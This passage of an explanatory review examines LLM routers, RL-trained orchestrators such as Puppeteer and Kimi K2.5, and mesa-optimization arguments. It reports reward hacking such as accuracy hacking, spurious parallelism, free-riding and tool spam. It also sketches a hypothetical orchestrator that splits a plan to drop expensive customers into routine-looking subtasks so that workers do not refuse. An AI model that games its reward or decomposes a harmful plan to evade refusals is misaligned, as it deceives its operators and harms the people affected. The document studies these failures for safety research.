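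Moslem and Kelleher (2026) take a more favorable view in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. They argue that a well-designed router can outperform the best single model by using each model's strengths. This requires models with different specialties. Wang and colleagues found little specialization in their set of models but some in an older collection, so routing may have been more useful when models differed more.

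### Accuracy hacking

Under the standard rule, a correct one-line answer earns as much credit as a correct ten-page answer. Providers charge by the amount of text, so the long answer costs far more. A router can therefore improve its score by calling the strong model on questions with short answers, where it is cheapest. Wang and colleagues call this accuracy hacking.

Escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave 59.5 percent accuracy, only 1.6 points below escalating the hardest fifth, and cost 1.5 percent as much. In five of the 14 commercial settings, questions with longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, although such questions are usually harder.

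This looks like reward hacking, but the study can't show that it is. Wang and colleagues observed the routers' choices but not their training, and they infer the incentive from how the field evaluates routers. They describe OpenRouter's router as picking the models its users had called most often for similar tasks in the past week. Three of the five settings belong to OpenRouter, so its customers' habits could explain those results just as well. Settling the question would require training the same router twice, once with the actual cost of each answer and once with a flat price per model, to see whether the preference for short answers disappears.

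### Two kinds of routing collapse

Some routers end up sending nearly every request to one model. Lai and Ye (2026) named this failure routing collapse in *When Routing Collapses*. They tested routers on a benchmark with eleven models, where each request has a maximum price and the router picks the model with the highest predicted score within that price. As the maximum rose, the share of requests going to GPT-4, the most expensive model, approached 100 percent. An oracle, a hypothetical router that knows in advance how well every model will answer, would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20 percent of requests.

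Near-ties between models seem to cause the collapse. On about 95 percent of the requests, the two best models did equally well. The oracle breaks such ties by choosing the cheaper model, but a predictor hardly ever produces an exact tie. If it gives GPT-4 a score of 0.801 and a cheap model 0.800, GPT-4 gets the request. When Lai and Ye added random noise to the oracle's scores, it also began to overuse GPT-4. The collapse also occurred when they tested routers on their training requests, so unfamiliar requests can't be the whole explanation. A penalty for cost would settle many near-ties in favor of the cheap model, so this kind of collapse depends partly on treating cost as a limit, with no penalty for spending below it.

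Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, found a collapse in the opposite direction. They labeled each training request with the smallest model, out of four, that had answered it well, and 79.3 percent of the labels went to the smallest of the four. The three routers trained on these labels chose that model almost every time, so they were right about 79.3 percent of the time. They had learned next to nothing about the requests. The result was the same when Garg and Sagtani replaced the description of each request with random numbers and, in a separate test, when they shuffled the labels. One router sent 621 requests to a model that was too weak and one to a model that was stronger than necessary.

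Changing the training objective so that rare labels counted for more partly reversed the collapse. The new router used all four models, but its accuracy on the labels fell from 79 to 42 percent, so a company that judged routers by label accuracy would have rejected it.

The labels were also flawed, because they relied on an AI judge to decide which answers were good. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge gave full marks to 58 percent of the largest model's answers, although about 82 percent were correct. Labels like these understate the large model's value, and a router that learned them perfectly would make the same error.

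Small prediction errors and unbalanced labels explain why, from traffic alone, one company's router could seem designed to spend money and another's to save it. The errors decide near-ties, and the unbalanced labels make giving the same answer every time look good.

### A plateau in accuracy

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The methods ranged from large trained networks to a simple lookup that finds similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. The top five methods, which included the simple lookup, differed by only 0.22 points of accuracy on average. The best routers were between 10.6 and 29.4 points below the oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks the best model for each request.

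Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. On hard requests, which few models could answer, the routers chose much the same models as on other requests, even though the correct answers were spread more widely among the models. More training data, larger networks for reading the requests and further training of those networks added only 1.24 points on average. The information needed to choose better may not be in the request, and a router might also need the beginning of a model's answer as input.

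On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers with similar scores chose different models for up to 70 percent of requests. Each router got some answers right that the other got wrong, and these differences largely cancelled out in the scores. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which choices a router will make. For example, two routers with the same score could differ in how they treat customers who write in poor English, and a company that looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice.

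### The measured objective and the intended one

There is a good case that trained routers optimize what their makers measure rather than what their makers want. Under the usual routing rule, a router that predicts correctly will give up on the hardest requests. A router can also get the best score by ignoring the request when the labels are imbalanced.

The problem also arises when engineers choose among finished routers. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated a company that promises its customers a maximum error rate and a minimum share of requests answered. The company audits a set of routers on fresh data and deploys the cheapest one that passes. In 32 percent of deployments, that router missed at least one of these targets on new requests. Cheap routers tend to sit close to the limits, and some pass an audit by luck, so picking the cheapest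 favors the lucky ones. The company's own search thus exploits noise in its measurements, even if no router does anything clever. Requiring a safety margin and allowing a somewhat higher cost reduced failures to 0.7 percent.

*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) tested whether routers trained on one AI judge's scores had merely learned that judge's tastes, and did not find that they had. The researchers retrained the routers with one judge and tested them with a judge from a different model family. The ranking of the methods and the gaps between them stayed about the same.

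The case that such routers have goals of their own is much weaker. Most of them only pick a model from a list, one request at a time, so they lack two of the three properties that make an optimizer dangerous: many options and foresight. They do have objectives with unintended consequences, but people chose those objectives and can edit them. Changing the labels, the budget or the price penalty altered the routers' behavior in ways that follow from their formulas.

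However, none of these studies tested for planning or a hidden goal. Nobody examined the predictors' internals to see whether they compare options, and good behavior on a benchmark can't rule that out. The evidence shows only that the failures so far have simpler explanations than planning or a hidden goal.

Some newer routers do have to account for later tasks. In *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), a router serves a known number of tasks from one fixed budget and may try each task several times. Its choice before each call depends on the failed answers so far and the money left. A third attempt at one task may use up money needed for a later one, so a router trained to solve as many tasks as possible has a reason to abandon some of them early.

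## Orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning

A router that serves many tasks from one budget has to account for how each choice affects later ones. An orchestrator has to do the same within a single job. If the support company's orchestrator prompts a model to explain a crash before the log file arrives, the model will return a guess, and the rest of the job will build on it. Engineers who train an orchestrator by reinforcement learning therefore treat the whole job as one episode, so that the final result counts toward the reward for every decision.

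### Workers as part of the environment

Engineers usually train only the orchestrator and keep the worker models frozen. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls this the cheapest and most common arrangement. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on its model of that name, gives two reasons. First, whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which workers did well, so it's unclear which ones to adjust. Second, adjusting all of them at once tends to make training unstable.

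Frozen workers are part of the orchestrator's environment, which is how *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes its own workers. During training, the orchestrator learns how these particular workers respond, including where they are weak. Suppose the support company rewards its orchestrator whenever a checking model approves a reply, and the checker approves almost anything that cites the manual. Training will then favor instructions that make the writing model cite the manual, whether or not the cited page is relevant.

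### How Puppeteer works

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) built Puppeteer, an orchestrator that directs a pool of agents. Each agent combines a model, a style of reasoning (such as criticizing or summarizing) and a set of tools. The orchestrator started as a version of the language model Llama 3.1.

At step t, the orchestrator reads the state Sₜ, which contains the agents' work so far and other context. It gives each agent a probability and draws one at random:

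aₜ ~ π(Sₜ, task)

The chosen agent produces an output, the software adds it to the state, and the orchestrator chooses again. The run ends when the orchestrator picks a special agent called the Terminator or reaches the step limit, four by default. A majority vote then combines the outputs into one answer.

The result r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a quality score between 0 and 1 for open-ended tasks. Step t also has a cost, Cₜ = F × log(1 + t/φ), where F reflects the computation used and φ is the maximum number of steps. The reward builds up backward from the last step, T:

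R_T = r − λC_T, and Rₜ = γRₜ₊₁ − λCₜ for earlier steps

Dang and colleagues set the cost weight λ to 0.1 and the discount γ, which slightly reduces the value of later results, to 0.99. With F = 1, φ = 4 and natural logarithms, a correct answer receives a total reward of 0.93 after two steps and 0.79 after four. If accuracy would be 80 percent after two steps, two more steps are worthwhile only when they raise it above 94 percent.

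REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, turns these rewards into changes to the orchestrator's parameters. After N runs, it estimates the direction of improvement as

(1/N) × Σ over runs [R × Σ over steps ∇ log π(aₜ | Sₜ)]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | Sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of the choice made at step t. The algorithm multiplies it by the reward for the whole run, so a reward of 0.93 makes every choice in the run more likely, including useless ones. Useless choices also appear in low-scoring runs, so over many runs the helpful choices become more likely relative to them.

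Dang and colleagues tested Puppeteer on arithmetic, general knowledge, software writing and sentence writing. With large models as agents, its average score rose from 0.689 before training to 0.773 afterward. With a mixture of small models, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the scores for arithmetic and software writing fell. But when every agent used the same small model, the average rose from 0.507 to 0.615, so the orchestrator can learn even when the agents are small.

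The agents came to process less text in almost every setting. With large models, the orchestrator learned to stop sooner. With small models, it used about as many agents as before but chose agents that processed less text. Zhang found no method that trains the decision to stop, but Puppeteer seems to do this with its Terminator.

The cost penalty can also train the orchestrator to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a task has a 5 percent chance of success after two steps and 15 percent after four. After the penalty, the expected rewards are −0.01 and −0.04, so training favors stopping after two steps, even though taking four would succeed three times as often. Routers that send the hardest requests to the cheap model do so for a similar reason. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by penalizing computation only when a team succeeds, because penalizing it in failed attempts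 would reward a failing team for quitting early.

### Structures that nobody specified

Puppeteer's pattern of work also became more compact during training, with most communication passing through a few agents that the orchestrator used repeatedly. It became more cyclic as well, meaning that work more often returned to an agent that had already handled it. Dang and colleagues suggest that these cycles let agents check and refine one another's results.

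Nobody specified cycles or compactness, and the reward formula has no term for either. But the reward rises with correct answers and falls with computation, and a few strong agents that check each other's work could answer correctly with little computation. Dang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the cycles and compactness, but the structures and scores changed together, so the measurements don't show which caused the other.

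The cost penalty explains the small circle of agents more simply than an acquired goal of keeping the circle small, though an engineer who saw only the graphs might infer such a goal. Dang and colleagues report that increasing λ puts more emphasis on saving computation, and that without the penalty the system would revert to large-scale collaboration. By the retraining test of Kenton and colleagues, this suggests that the small circle is a means of earning the reward.

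### Kimi's three-part reward

Puppeteer chooses from a fixed list of agents. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to create its own workers, called sub-agents, and to write their assignments. Its reward was

r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

The term r_perf measures success on the task, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish is the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks.

Moonshot added r_parallel because orchestrators tended to do all the work alone, a failure it calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate may score better by working alone, and training can settle on working alone before the orchestrator finds a good way to divide the work. A bonus for creating sub-agents keeps it trying to delegate.

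But the bonus is easy to exploit. Suppose each sub-agent adds a naive bonus of 0.02 to the score. Ten mostly idle sub-agents with a 70 percent success rate score 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90, while two useful ones with an 80 percent success rate score 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.84. Without the bonus, the two useful sub-agents would score higher. Moonshot calls this kind of reward hacking spurious parallelism, and Zhang calls it pseudo-parallelism.

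The r_finish term helps because idle sub-agents don't finish anything. Suppose it adds 0.10 times the share of sub-agents that finish, and only two of the ten idle ones do. The two useful sub-agents now win, by 0.94 to 0.92. But the orchestrator could also give ten sub-agents trivial subtasks that they all finish:

| Strategy | Task success only | With agent bonus | With both bonuses | With both bonuses halved |
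|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful sub-agents | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Ten mostly idle sub-agents | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Ten sub-agents with trivial subtasks | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Trivial subtasks get a higher reward than useful ones when both bonuses are at full strength, but halving the bonuses reverses this. Moonshot gradually reduced (annealed) λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only task success was rewarded at the end. According to Zhang, Moonshot has not published the annealing schedule.

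Moonshot also limited the length of each job, counting only the steps that determine how long it takes:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the longest subtask in half reduces the count to 16. Adding seven idle sub-agents doesn't change the count, so the limit neither encourages nor penalizes creating them. An orchestrator that had learned to create surplus sub-agents might therefore continue after the bonuses reach zero, provided they didn't interfere with the task.

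The training produced useful delegation. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 percent with sub-agents and 60.6 percent alone. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many facts, it reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster with sub-agents than alone. Moonshot never told the model to work in parallel during training, but gave it many tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that its successor, K2.6, can use 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

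### More parallel work without more time saved

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading batches of files and finding the cause of a system failure. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or solve the problems themselves. The study measured the average number of sub-agents each orchestrator ran at once, and how much faster the job went than if the same work had run one piece at a time.

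Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, and it came ninth in average accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that the time saved depends on how well the orchestrator structures the work, since sub-agents may repeat each other's work or wait unnecessarily. *ParaAgent* (2026) similarly reports that making tool calls in parallel, without regard to which calls depend on others, worked no better than making them one at a time.

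These results are consistent with Kimi K2.5 continuing to create sub-agents after its bonus disappeared, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Qwen3.5, another company's model, also ran unusually many sub-agents. Kimi was also running in Gao and colleagues' software rather than Moonshot's, where it did save time. The study does show that an engineer can't judge an orchestrator by the number of sub-agents it runs.

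An AI judge also rated how well the models split up the work, assigned it and combined the results. The models were weakest at combining results. A reward for finished subtasks wouldn't correct this, because every sub-agent can finish its part while the orchestrator puts the parts together badly.

### Credit assignment over long runs

REINFORCE gives every choice in a run the same credit. This may be tolerable when a run has four steps, but a Kimi job can have more than a thousand. Zhang gives the example of a message that saves a 1,500-step job by showing that a plan won't work. With one reward for the whole job, that message gets the same credit as routine conversation. The decision to create a sub-agent is even harder to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Most academic systems in the survey trained on runs of about 100 decisions or fewer, so Zhang warns that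 their results may overstate how well these methods work at commercial scale.

Poor credit assignment can give an orchestrator behavior that nobody chose. If it called a summarizer in most of its early successful runs, it might keep doing so even though the summaries made no difference. This would be closer to a superstition than a goal, though an observer could mistake it for a preference for summaries. The behavior might persist even if summaries became harmful.

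Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing alternatives from the same point in a job. Their orchestrator, E³-ORCH, sets an intermediate objective, plans the subtasks that lead to it, and assigns them to workers. During training, the software returns to one of these decisions, keeps everything that happened before it, samples a new decision, and reruns the rest of the job. If the reruns do better, the improvement came from what happened from that decision onward.

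A decision's score also depends on how much evidence there is. If k of its n continuations succeed, the score is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed all n times. One success in one attempt scores 0.83, while four in four scores 0.996. A simple average would score both as 1.

E³-ORCH scored highest on each of seven benchmarks, ahead of Puppeteer and other trained orchestrators. When Liu and colleagues replaced the branching runs with independent ones, its scores fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points. When they removed the reward for low cost, its scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points, but its workers' price-weighted output rose by 24 to 82 percent. The orchestrator therefore kept costs down because its designers rewarded it for doing so.

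The orchestrator had also learned when to use the more expensive of its two workers. During training, the share of calls going to the cheaper worker rose from 59 to 75 percent on mathematics problems but fell from 55 to 32 percent on simulated household tasks. A fixed preference for the cheaper worker can't explain both changes.

Newer systems get more detailed feedback in other ways. *DynaFlow* (2026) has a teacher model complete tasks, keeps the runs that reach correct answers by proper delegation, and uses supervised learning to train the orchestrator to imitate them. The orchestrator therefore learns from good decisions as well as from results. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses feedback from the sub-agents to train the orchestrator on individual parts of a job.

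### Other ways to exploit the reward

Zhang lists five kinds of reward hacking in multi-agent systems. Researchers have reported all of them and directly measured at least two.

| Failure | What happens | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | The orchestrator creates sub-agents that do no useful work | Reward finished subtasks and count critical steps |
| Free-riding | An agent contributes little but shares the team's reward | Estimate each agent's contribution |
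| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages because a judge rewards them | Reward the outcome of the discussion |
| Tool spam | Agents make unnecessary tool calls because successful calls earn rewards | Reward tool calls only when they help the task |
| Verifier collusion | A model and its AI judge drift together until the judge's scores mean little | Use a check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion |

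Freezing the workers prevents them from learning to free-ride, but it doesn't stop the orchestrator from learning to exploit them. "Collusion" may be a misleading name for the last failure, since two models from the same family can share a blind spot without coordinating. All five failures are ordinary reward hacking, so none is evidence of a hidden goal.

### The preferences of prompted orchestrators

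Engineers can avoid these training problems by prompting a general-purpose model to act as the orchestrator, but such a model already tends to favor some models over others. In *ToolOrchestra*, an NVIDIA paper, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave 300 difficult exam questions and four models to call to GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, and prompted them to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 percent of cases, and Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5 in 73 percent.

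Su and colleagues suggest that models may favor their own relatives or default to the strongest model regardless of price. The evidence for favoritism is weak. GPT-5 may have favored the two OpenAI models because it judged them better than the only alternatives, two Qwen models. Qwen3-8B usually didn't choose its own relatives, though it could have.

With only basic tools such as web search and a code interpreter, GPT-5 scored 35.1 percent on the exam. When it could also call other models, its score fell to 21.2 percent, which Su and colleagues attribute to its reliance on GPT-5-mini. Nobody had given GPT-5 the goal of using GPT-5-mini, in the prompt or elsewhere. It had somehow acquired this tendency from training for other purposes.

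Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It scored 37.1 percent and spread its calls more evenly. It cost an average of 9 cents per question across this exam and another test, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5 with basic tools. During training, the researchers varied the available tools and their prices so that the orchestrator wouldn't learn a fixed preference.

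The reward can still encourage unnecessary tool calls. A failed run gets no points, while a successful run gets points for whatever the user prefers, which can include the number of calls to a particular tool. If a user prefers local search, the run with the most local searches scores highest among otherwise equal successful runs, even if some of those searches were pointless. This resembles a bonus for each sub-agent, although Su and colleagues don't report that their orchestrator exploited it.

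### Is an orchestrator just another agent?

A language model that gives instructions to other language models is arguably just another agent in the system. Any goal it acquired would then belong to that agent, and there would be no new question about the orchestration layer. The objection applies well to Kimi, because its sub-agents are frozen models from intermediate stages of training. If the orchestrator learned an unwanted goal, an engineer would look for it in one set of parameters, as with any other model.

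The objection is right about where the goal would be, but the goal could still be one that nobody intended and none of the workers has. The orchestrator also has more ways to pursue it than an ordinary agent. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, the orchestrator chooses each sub-agent's goal, information, tools and budget. Suppose the support company's orchestrator had learned to get rid of expensive customers. It could ask one worker to list customers with repeated complaints, another to estimate what they cost, and a third to draft a letter closing an account. Each request might look routine, so a worker that would have refused the whole plan might carry out its part.

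Replacing the workers can help show how much of a system's behavior comes from the orchestrator. Liu and colleagues trained E³-ORCH with small Qwen models as workers, then replaced them with GPT-5-mini without retraining the orchestrator. It still outperformed the other systems, which suggests that much of its skill was in its own parameters. They also added a third worker in one test and gave the orchestrator fuller worker descriptions in another. E³-ORCH improved in both tests, while MasRouter, another trained system, lost 7.8 to 9 points. MasRouter's performance depended more on the team and how it was described, so an engineer who studied only its controller might misjudge the whole system's behavior.

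The objection is harder to apply to the swarms that Jha and colleagues trained, which have no orchestrator. Every agent is a copy of the same model, so the agents differ only in the information they receive, and all of them get the same team reward. They learned when to share findings, took on complementary roles that nobody had assigned, and cut repeated work by nearly half. But these were small models collecting numbers and exploring mazes, and their shared goal came directly from the team reward.

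If an orchestrator has a goal of its own, the objection suggests looking for it in the orchestrator's parameters. Scores and call counts can't show whether those parameters encode a way of comparing possible plans or a large set of habits that earned high rewards in training.

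## Whether a trained controller would learn to search internally

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training will sometimes produce a system that compares plans instead of one that only follows habits. The argument has four premises:

1. When tasks vary a great deal, a system that searches for a good action at run time does better than one with a fixed set of habits.
2. A search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behavior, and training tends to favor compact solutions.
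3. Training can reach a search procedure through a series of small improvements.
4. The objective that the procedure uses may differ from the training objective.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Almost every chess game soon reaches a new position, so a program does better by working out the consequences of its moves. Search can also be more compact than memorization, since a general procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. If training favored short programs strongly enough, it might find the general procedure even when it used only one maze.

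### A toy model of the pull toward search

Hubinger and colleagues turn the premise about variety into a formula. They measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each halving of the remaining options, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training has P bits to spend. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Giving the controller x bits of search at run time costs f(x) bits of training, and the rest goes into tuning its habits, spread evenly over the N kinds of situation. The controller can apply its whole search to whichever situation comes up, so the total optimization behind each decision is

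(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest.

The paper doesn't specify f, so suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5. Search then uses 25 bits of P and contributes 5, while tuning contributes 9,975 / 10 = 997.5, for a total of 1,002.5. Tuning alone would give 1,000, so search adds only 2.5 bits overall. With 1,000 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives only 10 bits. The controller does best by searching as much as P allows, which is 100 bits, since 100² = 10,000.

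A limit on response time could prevent this. The last column shows what happens if the controller has time for only 3 bits of search:

| Kinds of situation | Tuning alone | Best amount of search | Search capped at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 1,002.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 13.0 |

In the varied environment, the cap reduces the gain from 90 bits to 3. A short list of options has a similar effect. A router that picks one of eight models can use at most 3 bits, because halving the list three times leaves one model. An orchestrator that assigns each of ten steps to one of five workers can use up to about 23 bits.

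The model nearly assumes its conclusion, because f(x) doesn't depend on N, which means that search takes the same amount of training to learn however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. But a controller that searches also has to predict where each option leads, and knowing how customers react to refunds doesn't help much with printer faults. If every kind of situation needed its own predictions, the amount needed might be closer to N × x². The total would then be P/N − x² + x, which is highest at x = 0.5, where search would add a quarter of a bit whether there were 10 kinds of situation or 1,000.

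The resources needed for search probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A language model serving as an orchestrator already knows a good deal about refunds and printers, so the assumption that search takes few resources is more reasonable for it than for a small router trained from scratch.

### Which controllers meet the conditions

Hubinger and colleagues discuss other conditions besides task variety. A network with more capacity can represent more complicated algorithms. Stored state, which the controller saves and reads back, lets it build on intermediate results. A penalty on running time discourages search, because training favors shortcuts worked out in advance. If engineers have already written search in ordinary code, the trained part also gains less from learning to search.

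The ratings below apply these conditions to typical designs. They are inferences, and individual products may differ.

| Controller | Task variety | Capacity | Stored state | Time to decide | Search already in code | Pressure toward learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Varied requests, few options | Usually small | Little | Very short | Usually | Low |
| Scheduler | Modest | Usually small | The current queue | Very short | Often | Low |
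| Memory manager | High | Small to large | Plenty, across tasks | Short to moderate | Partly, in retrieval | Medium |
| Orchestrator | High | Often a language model | The whole job so far | Long | Seldom | High |

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network that stores information from one episode to the next was completely hypothetical. Memory managers now do something similar every day, but they keep the information in a database rather than in the network.

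Penalizing an orchestrator for resource use often doesn't limit its own running time. A penalty for calling workers, like Puppeteer's, applies when the orchestrator tries out a bad plan, but not when it considers the plan internally and rejects it. Such a penalty could therefore strengthen the pressure toward internal search.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many narrow AI services instead of one general system might reduce that pressure. Multi-agent systems partly do this by giving workers restricted tasks, such as reading log files. But some component has to combine the services, and that component still has to handle the full variety of tasks. A customer-support orchestrator also has to anticipate what customers will do. People often act as optimizers, so a system that can reason about them may be able to reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing.

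Even under strong pressure to perform well, a controller may need only learned heuristics. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a model than on running it once, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this to favor highly tuned heuristics over search in many current systems. Router results fit that view, since a simple lookup of similar past requests did about as well as large trained networks.

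A network may also find a strategy that is neither habit nor search. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined an agent built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trained to learn new tasks quickly from recent experience. In some tasks, the agent had to find its way around a grid. Its internal representations of the grid came to match ordinary geometry, and it navigated without planning paths or following rising estimates of future reward. Earlier researchers had concluded from the behavior of similar agents that they were planning, so behavior alone may be a poor guide to whether a network is searching.

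### Whether training can find a search procedure

Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can miss a valuable algorithm whose parts are useless on their own. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests how serious this obstacle is, using a star-shaped graph in which several branches of equal length lead out from a center. The model receives a list of the links and the node at the end of one branch. It must name the first node on that branch without writing down intermediate steps. Tracing only part of the branch is no better than guessing, so training rewards the model only when the whole procedure works.

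A small transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved branches three links long but failed at four. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training on the puzzle, reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could give examples in the prompt but could not train further, reached seven. These language models are no longer the newest, but GPT-4o reached only two links further than the small transformer.

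Models seem to have trouble finding the procedure rather than carrying it out. Language models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight links never did better than chance, yet models trained on branches of five links could solve some puzzles with branches as long as eight. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the steps solved puzzles with branches of twenty links after only 20 training updates. By mixing easy and hard puzzles in training, earlier researchers had taught small transformers to plan at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything.

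These results are evidence against learned search in a router that answers in a single pass, but much weaker evidence against it in an orchestrator. Support jobs range from one step to dozens, so the easy ones could serve as a curriculum for the harder ones. An orchestrator built on a language model can also write out its reasoning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory of when training would encourage this. In this theory, a thought is an action that changes only the agent's internal state, and reinforcement learning favors such actions when they lead to better choices later. An engineer could read a written-out search, which is why Xu and colleagues consider the depth limit good for monitoring.

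The limit also depends on the training objective. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out the full path through a star graph with two branches. Those trained to predict one node at a time stayed at 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. During training they could see the earlier nodes of the correct path, so they learned to copy the next link without learning to choose a branch. Transformers trained to predict one additional node reached 100 percent. Having to predict the end of the path as well led them to look at the target first and trace the links backward. Predicting seven steps at once also raised accuracy from 10 to 87 percent on a standard logic puzzle that requires finding true and false values to satisfy a set of conditions. A developer who changed the objective for another reason, such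 as improving scores in mathematics, could therefore make learned planning much more likely.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that, in one simplified setting, training can produce depth-first search, which follows a path until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. They trained a two-layer transformer on search records from a single graph, with the nodes relabeled in every possible way. As training continues, the probability of an invalid step approaches zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment, the trained network also handled 300 random graphs.

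This is less than the premise about small improvements requires. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer by hand, chose special starting values for the second, and showed the network correct searches to imitate. The network learned to carry out a search without having to discover one from a reward for reaching the target. They also proved that look-ahead with k layers can grow as 1 + 2^(k−3), which is 129 steps for ten layers. That result is for a network they constructed, and the star graph experiments suggest that ordinary training may fall far short of it.

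### Planning inside trained networks

No network in this research is an orchestration layer. The closest comparison is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies such a network, trained on 900,000 puzzles by reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for moving a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. Nobody had given it a model of the game or a planning routine.

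The network stores its plans in grids of numbers that correspond to squares on the board. In one grid, a high number means that a box on that square will move down. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a path hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and weaken it, so an alternative can take over. If two paths compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

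Taufeeque and colleagues tested this description by interfering with the network. Erasing the contents of the 59 grids that hold plans cut the share of puzzles solved by 58 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by about 10 percent. By editing the movement grids, they could make the network take a different action of their choosing 88 percent of the time. When they strengthened the connections that extend plans, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle despite having trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

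Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that it acts as an agent. This is the best evidence so far that training can produce search. The label "mesa-optimizer" is debatable, because its strict definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The researchers compare the numbers in the grids to estimates of how good a move is, but they also say that the numbers differ from ordinary reward estimates in several ways. The network does generate alternative paths, drop bad ones and select among the rest, which a set of habits would not do.

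*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found similar plans in a network of the same design trained on Mini PacMan. The Sokoban network seemed to plan to the end of the puzzle, but the Mini PacMan network had no fixed horizon, so how far ahead a network plans may depend on the task as well as its design.

Researchers have also found look-ahead in Leela, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search written by engineers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined only the network, which has 109 million parameters and proposes a move in a single pass. The network represented later moves in a winning sequence, and interfering with those representations affected its choice of the first move. But the network is trained to match the moves that the hand-written search explores most, so it may have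 learned to look ahead because its training data came from a program that did.

Evidence from language models is more relevant to orchestrators, since many orchestrators are language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is..." To continue with "an" rather than "a," a model must already represent the word "accountant." The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an," and suppressing its internal representation of "accountant" made it less likely to do so. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had a weaker version of the same mechanism. In rhyming couplets, the models often picked a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

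Choosing "a" or "an" to suit the next word is very different from comparing ways to run a support job. Generalizing from one model to another is also risky, because *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that whether planning becomes concentrated in a particular part of a model depends on the model's size and architecture.

### The goal of a learned search

Suppose an orchestrator has learned to search. Hubinger and colleagues describe how its mesa-objective would relate to the base objective in two steps:

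θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

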